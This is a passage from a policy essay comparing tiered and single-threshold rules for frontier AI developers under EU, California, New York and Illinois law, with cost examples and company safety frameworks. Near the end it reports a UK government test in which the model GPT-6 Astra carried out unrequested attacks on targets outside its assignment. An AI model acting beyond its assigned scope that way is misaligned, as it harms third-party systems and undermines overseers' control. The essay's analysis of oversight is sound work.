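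The gap between the two classes is wider than it may look from the lists. A smaller frontier developer with, say, $300 million in revenue must state which languages its model supports, but SB 53 does not require it to assess whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. If such an incident happens, the developer must report it. The law's civil penalties for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. Employees of either class of developer can sue if they suffer retaliation.

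The legislature gave part of its reasoning in the text of SB 53. It wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it accepted that such companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation. But a company with a model above 10^26 FLOP and less than $500 million in revenue is not behind the frontier by the law's own definition. The statute elsewhere describes large frontier developers as "well-resourced", which better explains the revenue line. Among developers whose models may be dangerous because of the compute used to train them, the revenue line identifies those that can afford to do much about the danger.

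By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what it must consider, including whether a developer can tell in advance which class it will be in and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would have to make any change to the law. The review covers only the existing definitions, so it could lead to a revenue threshold of $1 billion, for example, but the department has no instruction to consider a third class.

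### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, adopts California's two thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS reports that an earlier version would instead have covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute, along with some cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones.

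New York's duties are mostly the same as California's, although its law has no whistleblower protections and gives developers less time to report an incident. The main addition applies to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts. They must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law.

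Illinois uses the same two thresholds but requires more of developers above the second. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each large frontier developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law's transparency and risk-management rules. The engrossed bill, an earlier version published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It also gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the requirements for disclosure statements and whistleblower rules start on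 1 January 2027, and those for frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028.

Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because large developers operate in all of them. Shared thresholds save developers from working out a different classification in each state. They also make the jump in duties larger, since a developer whose revenue passes $500 million enters the upper class in all three states at once. If the states had chosen $300 million, $500 million and $1 billion, developers would have taken on the same duties in three smaller steps, but the rules would have been more confusing.

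According to CSIS, a Massachusetts bill uses California's tests, while a Michigan bill bases its threshold on spending. The Michigan bill would cover a developer whose compute spending exceeded $5 million for one model and $100 million for all its models over the previous twelve months. This would include a company that spent heavily on experiments before training a cheap but capable model.

Congress could override all of the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would replace burdensome state rules, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. An executive order in June created a framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. CSIS notes that participation is voluntary, so the framework creates no new class of developers with binding duties.

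### The duties side by side

The table compares the EU's two classes with California's. It includes New York and Illinois where they add something for large frontier developers. The EU entries combine the Act's duties with the Code's account of how to meet them.

| Duty | EU: any general-purpose model | EU: model with systemic risk | California: frontier developer | California: large frontier developer |
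|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies building on the model | Yes, unless open source | Yes | No | No |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public report with basic facts about each new model | No | No, though the Code may require a public safety summary | Yes | Yes |
| Written framework for managing severe risks | No | Yes, under the Code | No | Yes |
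| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No | Yes | No | As its own framework provides |
| Reducing severe risks | No | Yes | No | As its own framework provides |
| Sharing the results of risk assessments | No | With the AI Office | No | In a public summary |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | No separate duty | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluation or audit | No | Evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | No | Optional; Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028 |
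| Protecting the model against theft | No | Yes; the Code exempts models weaker than a downloadable one | No | Must describe its practices in its framework |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truthful statements about catastrophic risk | No separate duty | No separate duty | Yes | Yes, and about its framework |
| Whistleblower protection | Through a separate EU directive | Through a separate EU directive | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
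| Disclosure statement and payment to the state | No | No | No | Not in California; required in New York and Illinois |

In both the EU and California, developers in the lower tier mostly have to provide information. Only those in the upper tier must assess their models for severe risks and address them. California's large developers have more freedom than the EU's, because SB 53 requires them to publish and follow a framework but lets them decide most of what it contains.

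### Three developers

Suppose three independent companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each offer one model in the EU and all three states, and the state laws are fully in force.

Alder trained its model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. In the EU it has the basic duties, and if it releases the model as open source, its only duties are the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission could still designate the model if it proved unexpectedly capable. In the three states, Alder has no duties under these laws. Even $2 billion in revenue wouldn't change that, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have met the compute test.

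Birch trained its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and had $300 million in revenue last year. In the EU it is in the upper class and must test its model, reduce the risks and secure the model against theft. It is probably too big for the Code's concessions to small firms. In the states it is in the lower class, so it must publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or an auditor.

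Cedar also used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its revenue was $30 billion. In the EU, it has the same duties as Birch. In the states, it has all the duties in the last column, including the Illinois audit and the payments to New York and Illinois.

The EU groups Birch with Cedar because their models used the same amount of training compute, while the states separate them because Cedar has a hundred times Birch's revenue. If Birch left the European market, no law described here would require it to check its model for dangerous capabilities. While it stays, it has to do that work for the EU, so its exemption in California saves it less work than one might expect.

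A fourth company, with a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would be in the EU's upper class and outside the American laws altogether. About fifteen of the models in CSIS's count were between the EU and American thresholds.

### Two classes and a flat top

The EU and California laws each have two thresholds, which makes them a simple form of graduated tiers. Alder and Birch have different duties in the EU, and Birch and Cedar have different duties in California.

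But the tiers stop at low thresholds. If Birch's revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million, then from the following January it needs a published framework, risk summaries for each model, regular summaries for the Office of Emergency Services and an internal reporting channel. It also needs a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois, and an auditor in Illinois, for which the engrossed bill allows 90 days. Its revenue can then grow sixtyfold, to match Cedar's $30 billion, without adding any duties. The same is true of compute. A model trained with 10^28 FLOP puts its developer in the same class as one trained with just over 10^26, and the EU's upper class is wider still, because it starts at 10^25.

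New York's charge may be a small exception. The RAISE Act requires the state to divide its supervision costs among large frontier developers in "pro rata" shares. If the state bases the shares on revenue, Cedar would pay about sixty times as much as a developer just over the threshold, but it would not have to be any safer.

Keeping duties the same for every company above a revenue threshold is easy to defend, since a company with $30 billion in revenue does not necessarily have a more dangerous model than one with $600 million. Someone who accepts this could still find it odd that duties don't rise with capability either.

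In practice, obligations often rise with capability, but in steps that the developers choose. Under the Code, each signatory must divide every major systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above any its current model has reached, and the signatory must describe the protections it would need at each tier. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain the capability thresholds it uses, and allows these to have several tiers. Two developers with equally capable models can therefore set their tiers in different places and attach different protections to them. This is roughly as if each G-SIB set its own buckets and surcharges, and the regulator mainly checked that the bank kept to them.

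## The case for a single threshold

Defenders of a single threshold can accept that some developers above it are far more dangerous than others. The strongest version of their case is that lawmakers should set one high threshold, give every developer above it the same broad duties, and let a regulator who knows the developers individually account for their differences. No single author makes the whole case. Its parts come from work on related questions: Ball and Ramakrishnan on whether to designate models or companies, Google on a particular set of proposed EU tiers, and the economist Louis Kaplow on exemptions for small firms in general.

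### Knowing the duties in advance

Some duties only work if a developer knows about them early. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly manage its training data as a law requires if it learns only after releasing the model that the law applies. They therefore see an advantage in indicators that are known early, such as training compute.

Several thresholds could use the same early indicator, so this point alone doesn't favour having only one. But a single threshold leaves fewer developers in doubt about their class. Suppose a developer can predict its own value on the invented indicator, which runs from 0 to 100, to within 10 points. With one threshold at 50, only developers that expect a value between 40 and 60 are unsure of their duties. With thresholds at 25, 50, 75 and 90, developers across three quarters of the scale are unsure.

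Less is at stake at each of the four thresholds than at a single one. A developer that may have to do either 20 or 30 days of testing can plan for 30. Preparing for the higher tier is harder when it requires something of a different kind, such as a secure facility that takes a year to build.

Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether people agree on how to measure an indicator and whether outsiders can check it. If companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this danger with earlier AI policy in New York. Each extra threshold gives companies another decision about whether they are covered.

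But their report at best partly supports a single threshold. Its main advice is to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule: revenue or head count to spare start-ups, test results to prevent misuse, and the number of users to limit widespread disruption. A law with all three purposes might then need three thresholds. They also agree with earlier researchers that no single metric is adequate for all AI systems. A law can meet that objection by using several metrics and still have only one upper class, as the EU's does. When the Commission decides whether a model belongs in that class, it can consider not only compute but also the size of the training data, energy use, test results, or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

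### A handful of developers

In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier AI. If they were divided into four tiers, each tier would hold about two companies. Lawmakers would in effect be writing separate rules for companies they could name, and those companies would have strong reason to lobby over the wording of their own tier. A supervisor overseeing eight companies can learn what is unusual about each without sorting them into tiers.

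Tiers can be practical even when a rule covers few firms. Only eight American banks are G-SIBs, yet the Federal Reserve wants to sort them into bands of 20 points. This takes little extra work because each band changes only one number, the surcharge. Safety duties for AI developers are mostly written requirements, so somebody has to draft a version for each tier, and the regulator then has to interpret it with only one or two companies to learn from. The small number of developers is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid tiers with differently worded duties than to avoid tiers that differ only in a number.

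The number also depends on where the line is, and the EU's lower line already takes in more models than the American ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold would cover only a small group of developers. They expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the leading models. Legislators who are not AI specialists could keep track of it. A high threshold would also spare start-ups compliance costs that might otherwise push the market towards a few big firms, and it would let the government's scarce technical staff focus on the developers that matter most.

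A company could try to avoid designation by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has tools against this, such as the tests bank regulators use to decide whether two firms are under common control. They add that the attempt would be obvious in an industry with so few companies.

They are more troubled by the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies well below the line, and they admit they have no very good answer. They raise the option of a separate set of rules, in effect a second tier, for companies behind the frontier, if there are few enough of them to manage. Their argument is about what should trigger the rules, and it is compatible with more than one level of duties.

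### What an indicator can tell apart

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) explains that finer legal distinctions take more work to write, learn and apply. They are most useful when the harm varies a lot between cases and it is easy to tell which case is which. A distinction has little benefit if officials end up sorting cases largely at random.

AI indicators come close to that last condition when they are used to compare leading models. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1 model, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A scale based on training compute would probably have placed o1-mini below models it beat. A similar problem arises when large numbers of small models work together as one system, since each may have used little compute.

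Bad ranking is also a problem for a single compute threshold, though. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, which is worse than putting it one tier too low. A poor indicator favours a single threshold only if it separates the frontier from everything else well but ranks developers within the frontier badly. Spending on AI research may well be like that. A company that spends $2 billion a year is plainly in a different category from one that spends $20 million, but it is hard to say whether a company spending $8 billion poses more danger than one spending $4 billion. And once the law covers OpenAI as a company, the company's duties can extend to o1-mini regardless of that model's compute.

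Kaplow's article doesn't support simplicity for its own sake. Few people would want the same speed limit on every road, though that would be the simplest traffic law. He also observes that the work of learning detailed rules falls mainly on the people who need them. Most drivers can ignore rules about routes for hazardous cargo, while those who carry it regularly will study them. Companies that spend billions on AI can afford to learn four tiers of duties. The precision argument therefore depends almost entirely on how badly the indicator ranks developers, and it would weaken if capability tests became reliable.

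### Boundaries to define and dispute

Lawmakers who use compute as an indicator have to say what counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that they would need to answer:

- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- Does compute count if the developer spent it on an experimental technique that did not improve the model?
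- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, is all of that use training?
- If a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design, does a new model with that design inherit the coverage, even if its own compute is below the threshold?

States could answer these questions differently, leaving the same model covered in one state and exempt in another. Regulators might also have to audit training records to catch developers that stay just under the line, without any gain in safety.

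A second threshold on the same indicator can use the same definitions, but the details of those definitions will then matter to more developers. If counting restarts adds 10 percent to a developer's total, only developers within about 10 percent of a threshold have a reason to dispute whether restarts count, and adding thresholds increases the number of developers in that position. A tier based on a new indicator takes more work because lawmakers have to write new definitions.

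In 2023, EU negotiators were considering common requirements for all foundation models (large models that companies can adapt to many uses), with extra requirements for two groups, "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google's October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, argued that the groups overlapped, that nobody could tell a less capable foundation model from a general-purpose system, and that the negotiators had not identified any particular risk from systems "at scale". Google also expected inconsistent enforcement if a central office supervised some tiers and at least 27 national authorities supervised the rest of the AI Act. If the EU had to add a tier, Google wanted it to cover one clearly defined set of models.

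Google had a commercial interest in the outcome. It develops advanced models and can distribute them to an enormous number of users, so it was an obvious candidate for both groups. In its paper, Google also opposed thresholds based on compute, data or users. It preferred tests of models' capabilities, but wanted voluntary codes, written with industry, to determine which models those tests would cover. It called compulsory outside testing before and after release unworkable. Together, these positions would have simplified the law and reduced Google's obligations under it.

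The complaint about overlapping groups is still valid. If two tiers use different definitions and the same model can fall into both, its developer has to work out how two sets of duties fit together. Bank buckets avoid this because they divide a single scale, so each bank falls into only one bucket. Google's objection therefore applies to badly designed tiers, and a defender of graduated rules could accept all of it.

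### The fixed cost of supervision

Another argument for a single threshold is economic and doesn't depend on the faults of any indicator. Part of the cost of supervision is the same for every firm, because each developer has to set up a compliance team and the regulator has to learn how each company works. The benefit of supervision is larger for firms that would otherwise do more harm.

Suppose supervision costs $2 million a year for each developer, plus $1 for every unit of service the developer sells. It reduces the expected harm to other people from $6 per unit to $1.

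| Units sold | Harm prevented | Cost of supervision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.5 million | $2.1 million | –$1.6 million |
| 400,000 | $2 million | $2.4 million | –$0.4 million |
| 600,000 | $3 million | $2.6 million | $0.4 million |
| 2 million | $10 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| 20 million | $100 million | $22 million | $78 million |

Each unit brings a net saving of $4, so the savings cover the cost of supervision at 500,000 units. Lawmakers should exempt developers below that point and apply the duties to the rest. The table shows no need for a second threshold, because the net benefit of these duties keeps rising as developers grow.

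The reasoning holds for one fixed package of duties. If lawmakers could add a more expensive package, it would have its own, probably higher, break-even point. The fixed-cost argument supports one threshold for each package, so it supports a single threshold for the whole law only if the duties can't sensibly be separated.

The table also assumes that developers sell the same amount whether or not the law covers them. Kaplow drops that assumption in his paper on exemptions. In his model, as in the table, supervision has a fixed cost and a cost per unit, and it reduces harm without eliminating it. The government can see how much each firm produces but not how efficient the firm is. When lawmakers exempt firms below a certain output, the most efficient firms produce more than that and accept supervision. Firms in the middle cut their output to the exempt level. The least efficient firms would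 have produced less than that anyway, so their output doesn't change.

Kaplow shows that the clustering can do good or harm, although people usually regard it as a pure loss. Suppose a developer would sell 600,000 units under supervision, but cuts back to 500,000 to stay exempt and makes the same profit either way. The compliance costs it saves equal the earnings it gives up, so the only change for society is in the harm to others. That harm rises from $600,000 to $3 million, because each unit does $6 of damage instead of $1. But if supervision reduced the harm per unit only from $6 to $5.50, the supervised developer would cause $3.3 million of harm, so cutting back would be a small improvement.

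Kaplow finds that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption. The best exemption can even be zero, however expensive compliance is. Suppose the developer in the table that sells 400,000 units makes a profit of $1 million a year while exempt. Supervision would cost $2.4 million, so the developer would close. Society would lose the $1 million of profit and avoid $2.4 million of harm, for a net gain of $1.4 million. The break-even calculation resulted in an exemption because it left out the possibility that the developer would close.

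Applying this result to AI developers requires care. In Kaplow's model, the value of a firm's output is its price, so the model leaves out benefits that buyers don't pay for, such as research that other companies build on. If a small developer closed, society could lose more than the developer's profit. On the other hand, the model assumes that harm is proportional to output, while a single very capable AI model could cause a catastrophe even with few paying customers. Kaplow finds that the more harm unsupervised output does, the lower the exemption should be. That counts against a generous revenue exemption like SB 53's for developers whose models have already passed the compute threshold.

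Kaplow's evidence on real firms is also mixed. Gourio and Roys (2012) document in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* that many French firms have exactly 49 employees because heavier regulation starts at 50. But Kaplow also quotes research on Portugal, where firms seem to face no such barrier and instead grow more slowly as many small costs build up. Replacing one large jump in regulation with several small ones may therefore spread the disincentive to grow across a wider range of firm sizes.

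### Whether a flat duty can scale itself

Defenders of a single threshold respond to the complaint that it treats all covered developers alike by arguing that the same duty can require different amounts of work. A developer told to assess and mitigate its own risks has little to do if its model can barely help with a cyberattack, and a great deal to do if the model can carry one out alone. The effort rises smoothly with the danger, so lawmakers don't need to write separate tiers.

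The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks has this form. SB 53's framework requirement also has it, but more loosely, since the safeguards follow from thresholds that the developer sets for itself.

Somebody has to decide how much mitigation is enough. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $5 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm, of which the developer itself would bear only $3 million. Society would gain from the safeguard, but the developer would lose $2 million by adopting it. If the developer alone decides, its effort will rise with its own share of the losses, which may be a small part of the total.

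SB 53 does little to correct this. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). A developer that promises a lot therefore runs more risk of a penalty than one that promises little and keeps to it. The maximum also doesn't increase with the developer's size. It is about 0.17 percent of revenue for a company with $600 million in revenue, but about 0.003 percent for one with $30 billion. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach".

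Public frameworks put some pressure on developers, since journalists, customers and employees can compare the frameworks. An outside auditor also helps, but one who checks only whether a developer follows its framework will pass a developer that follows a weak one.

An open-ended duty scales properly when a regulator can review a developer's assessment and tell it to do more. This is because, as Kaplow argued in a 1997 article, people take the trouble to learn how harmful their conduct is only if they expect officials to treat more and less harmful conduct differently. In the EU, signatories to the Code must at least send their reasoning to the AI Office, so officials can examine it and disagree.

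Review by a regulator weakens one of the attractions of a single threshold, because the more a duty depends on an official's later judgement, the less a developer can know in advance about what it requires. A regulator can reduce this uncertainty by publishing guidance on what it expects at different levels of capability, but detailed guidance of that kind would in effect be a set of tiers.

A regulator could closely review five to ten developers if it had enough people who understand the technology, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments are short of them. With thirty developers above the threshold, the same staff would have at most a third as much time for each, and the companies would make more of the decisions about how much safety is enough.

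## The case for a few tiers

A regulator with thirty developers to supervise but only enough experts for ten could concentrate on those whose models can do the most damage. Defenders of graduated tiers want the law itself to set these priorities. They argue that developers above a single threshold differ so much in risk that one set of duties will be too light for some or too heavy for others. They think three or four named levels would correct most of this mismatch and still be easy to administer.

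Suppose 25 of the 30 developers would each cause $5 million of expected harm a year, and the other five $200 million each. Lawmakers can choose between a light package of duties, which costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents half the harm, and a heavy one, which costs $10 million a year and prevents 90 percent.

| Rule | Net benefit per lower-risk developer | Net benefit per higher-risk developer | Total for all thirty |
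|---|---|---|---|
| Light package for everyone | $1.5 million | $99 million | $532.5 million |
| Heavy package for everyone | –$5.5 million | $170 million | $712.5 million |
| Heavy package for the riskiest five only | $1.5 million | $170 million | $887.5 million |

If lawmakers can have only one package, they should pick the heavy one, although it costs the 25 safer developers more than it saves. Having two tiers is worth another $175 million, but that gain depends on the regulator identifying the five riskier developers. If it picked five at random for the heavy package, the total would average about $560 million, which is worse than applying the heavy package to everyone.

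A few tiers are enough because each extra one helps less. In the earlier example of outside testing, suppose that the ideal amount rises evenly from 0 to 40 days and that developers are spread evenly along the scale. A flat requirement of 20 days misses the ideal by 10 days on average. Two tiers, of 10 and 30 days, miss it by 5, four tiers by 2.5 and eight by 1.25. Going from one tier to four removes three quarters of the original mismatch, and doubling the number to eight removes only another eighth.

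A few tiers also take less drafting than critics suggest if each tier keeps the duties of the one below and adds to them. Lawmakers then write only the additions for each higher tier, and a developer that moves up can keep its existing compliance work.

### The European negotiations of 2023

The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint from a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed three tiers of this kind for the EU's AI Act:

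- Generative AI systems, meaning products built on top of models, would have the fewest duties. There were more than 400 providers.
- "Type-I" general-purpose models would have more. About 14 companies provided them.
- "Type-II" models, the cutting edge, would have the full set. About 10 companies provided them, six of which also had Type-I models.

These numbers are a good reason to use tiers. Without them, a law would have had to either impose the full set of duties on at least 400 companies, only ten of which were at the cutting edge, or impose only the lightest duties and require too little of those ten.

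The Future Society wanted to sort models by the generality of their capabilities, which it thought predicted risk quite well. Until somebody found a better measure, training compute would stand in for generality, because developers know the figure and can predict it from their budgets. A model that was extremely good at designing viruses would be a problem for this scheme, since it could be dangerous without being general.

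The politics also favoured tiers. In December 2022, the EU's member governments had agreed in the Council to regulate general-purpose AI only in connection with high-risk uses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) points out that a developer could have escaped regulation by forbidding those uses in its terms. The European Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model. Tiers offered a compromise, with some duties for all models and more for a few.

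After a meeting on 24 October 2023, agreement on a tiered approach seemed likely, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). But by mid-November several governments, including France and Germany, were opposing stricter rules for "high-impact" models, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported. On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that asked for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, described the three governments' position as "mandatory self-regulation" and noted that the developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the burden of compliance.

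The Mozilla Foundation argued that tiers would help small companies. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model may be unable to fix a flaw in that model, so it is better off if the law makes the model's developer deal with the flaw first. Tiers would place the strictest safeguards on the biggest and most capable models. The start-up's position is a strong argument for regulating model developers at all, but a weaker one for giving them different duties, because a start-up can also inherit flaws from a model in a lower tier.

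On 28 November Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed replacing the October plan's two overlapping upper groups with a single upper class. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) presumed that a model belonged in this class if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. These two tests look like numerical versions of the two October groups. A model that met both would have had only one set of extra duties, which dealt with Google's complaint about overlap.

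Google also objected to counting users, and the November text did not resolve that objection. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* argued that a model with few users could have large consequences if those users made decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another model for trivial tasks.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Kutterer's account, which relies on a leaked draft, shows that the two tiers remained but their contents changed within ten days.

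| | Proposal of 28 November | Deal of 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that puts a model in the upper class | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users | Enough by itself | One factor the Commission may consider |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Upper class only |

The threshold for the upper tier fell, and the lower tier lost its most demanding duty. By CSIS's count for May 2026, the new threshold covers about six times as many models as the old one. Where the threshold sits has probably mattered at least as much to developers as whether to have tiers, which the negotiators spent the autumn debating.

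The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has since proposed a third tier for the AI Act. Models above a further compute threshold would be presumed to pose "severe systemic risk" and would face requirements meant to prevent dangerous capabilities from forming. This would divide the EU's wide upper class, but it would rely on compute to rank the leading models against each other, the purpose for which compute is least reliable.

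### Licences and the American proposals of 2026

Some schemes with three levels are not graduated tiers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from a group that campaigns for strict controls, describes a "three-tiered licensing system":

- A training licence for developers that plan to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. They must submit plans for reducing risk, including a way to shut down a system that poses unacceptable danger.
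- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence for companies that build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless they significantly increase what the model can do.

Each licence covers a different activity. A developer doesn't move from one to the next as its models become more dangerous, and training has just one threshold. The compute licence does have a low threshold. A data centre at that threshold would need about three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, so ControlAI's plan would require licences for many data centres that could not train a frontier model alone in any reasonable time.

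Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a federal law in August 2026 with a single threshold and no tiers above it. The law would cover any developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every covered developer would publish a safety framework, submit to government examination, and report each quarter on how far AI is automating its research.

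ARI's plan introduces gradation through the frameworks. For each kind of danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, a developer would have to state the test results or model behaviour at which it must respond. SB 53 has a similar requirement, but under ARI's plan the government would set minimum standards for the frameworks and could reject one as inadequate. Later revisions of the standards could not reduce the public's margin of safety.

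OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asks Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It never describes its scheme as tiered, but it gives different duties to "companies", "large frontier developers", "the most capable frontier models" and developers "above specified capability thresholds". It gives no figures for any of these categories.

Applying the plan to Alder, Birch and Cedar requires some assumed figures. Suppose that Congress keeps the states' thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Suppose also that Birch and Cedar both used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but Cedar's model is much better at finding security flaws and is the only one that exceeds the capability thresholds. In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

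| Trigger | Added duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Evaluate severe risks, add safeguards, publish a framework, report incidents, protect the model against theft | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large frontier developer | Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| One of the most capable models | Evaluation by CAISI before public release | No | No | Yes |
| Developer above capability thresholds | Periodic technical assessment by certified outsiders | No | No | Yes |

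Birch would have to do more than it does under SB 53. The plan would also separate Birch from Cedar by how dangerous their models are, not only by revenue.

If Birch had the more capable model, it would need the CAISI evaluation and the periodic assessments but no yearly audit, while Cedar would need the audit and neither of the others. The four levels therefore don't follow a single order from fewest to most obligations. A law can use revenue to decide who can afford an audit and capability to decide whose model needs testing, but then a developer may be in a high tier for one purpose and a low tier for another.

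OpenAI says that narrow targeting will protect start-ups. Khan (2026) replies, in a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that the audit and the evaluation are still a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier. The cost to a start-up depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for the audit and the evaluation, and OpenAI leaves both undecided. The objection applies to any tier with expensive duties, though a growing company can pay several small costs more easily than a single large one.

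Khan's criticism of the top level is more serious. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A tier is supposed to direct a regulator's attention to the most dangerous models, but if too many arrived at once, CAISI could miss its deadlines and developers could release those models before it finished its reviews.

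### Ladders that companies write

Developers set successive capability tiers in their own safety frameworks. When tests show that a model has reached a tier, the company must add the protections it has promised for that tier, regardless of the model's training compute or the company's revenue.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each of several dangers. A model is at High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and at Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model is at Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do damage before any customer has used it.

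According to its system card, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity at launch, and OpenAI did so only as a precaution. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

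The new level, Critical, meant tighter access and controls but did not keep Astra off the market. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI began to release Astra two days after the announcement, first to selected organisations, with a wider release planned for the following days.

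An outside test suggests that the two levels mark a real difference. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, in a simulated computer network. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Compute and revenue thresholds could not have revealed this difference because they don't measure how models behave.

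Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could help skilled teams make new weapons that might do far more damage than past catastrophes. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed CB-2.

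It is reasonable to ask how much more help the model would have to give. Anthropic may well be right, since making an existing weapon with expert help is easier than inventing a new one. But Anthropic is making this judgement itself, and it would face greater demands if it decided differently.

The main weakness of the ladders as a model for law is that the companies wrote them, decide which level a model has reached, and can rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). ARI's minimum standards are meant to limit developers' freedom to revise their commitments at will.

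Two leading companies already use their ladders to sort models by capability, and they make costly decisions based on the results. This answers one objection to legal tiers, that capability is too hard to measure. It is much less clear whether different companies would place the same model on the same level, as a legal tier would require.

### Four categories of American banks

American bank regulation moved from a single threshold to a few tiers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set stricter standards for banks with more than $50 billion in total assets. Many of these banks were far smaller and simpler than JPMorgan, and they complained that the rules were too heavy. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

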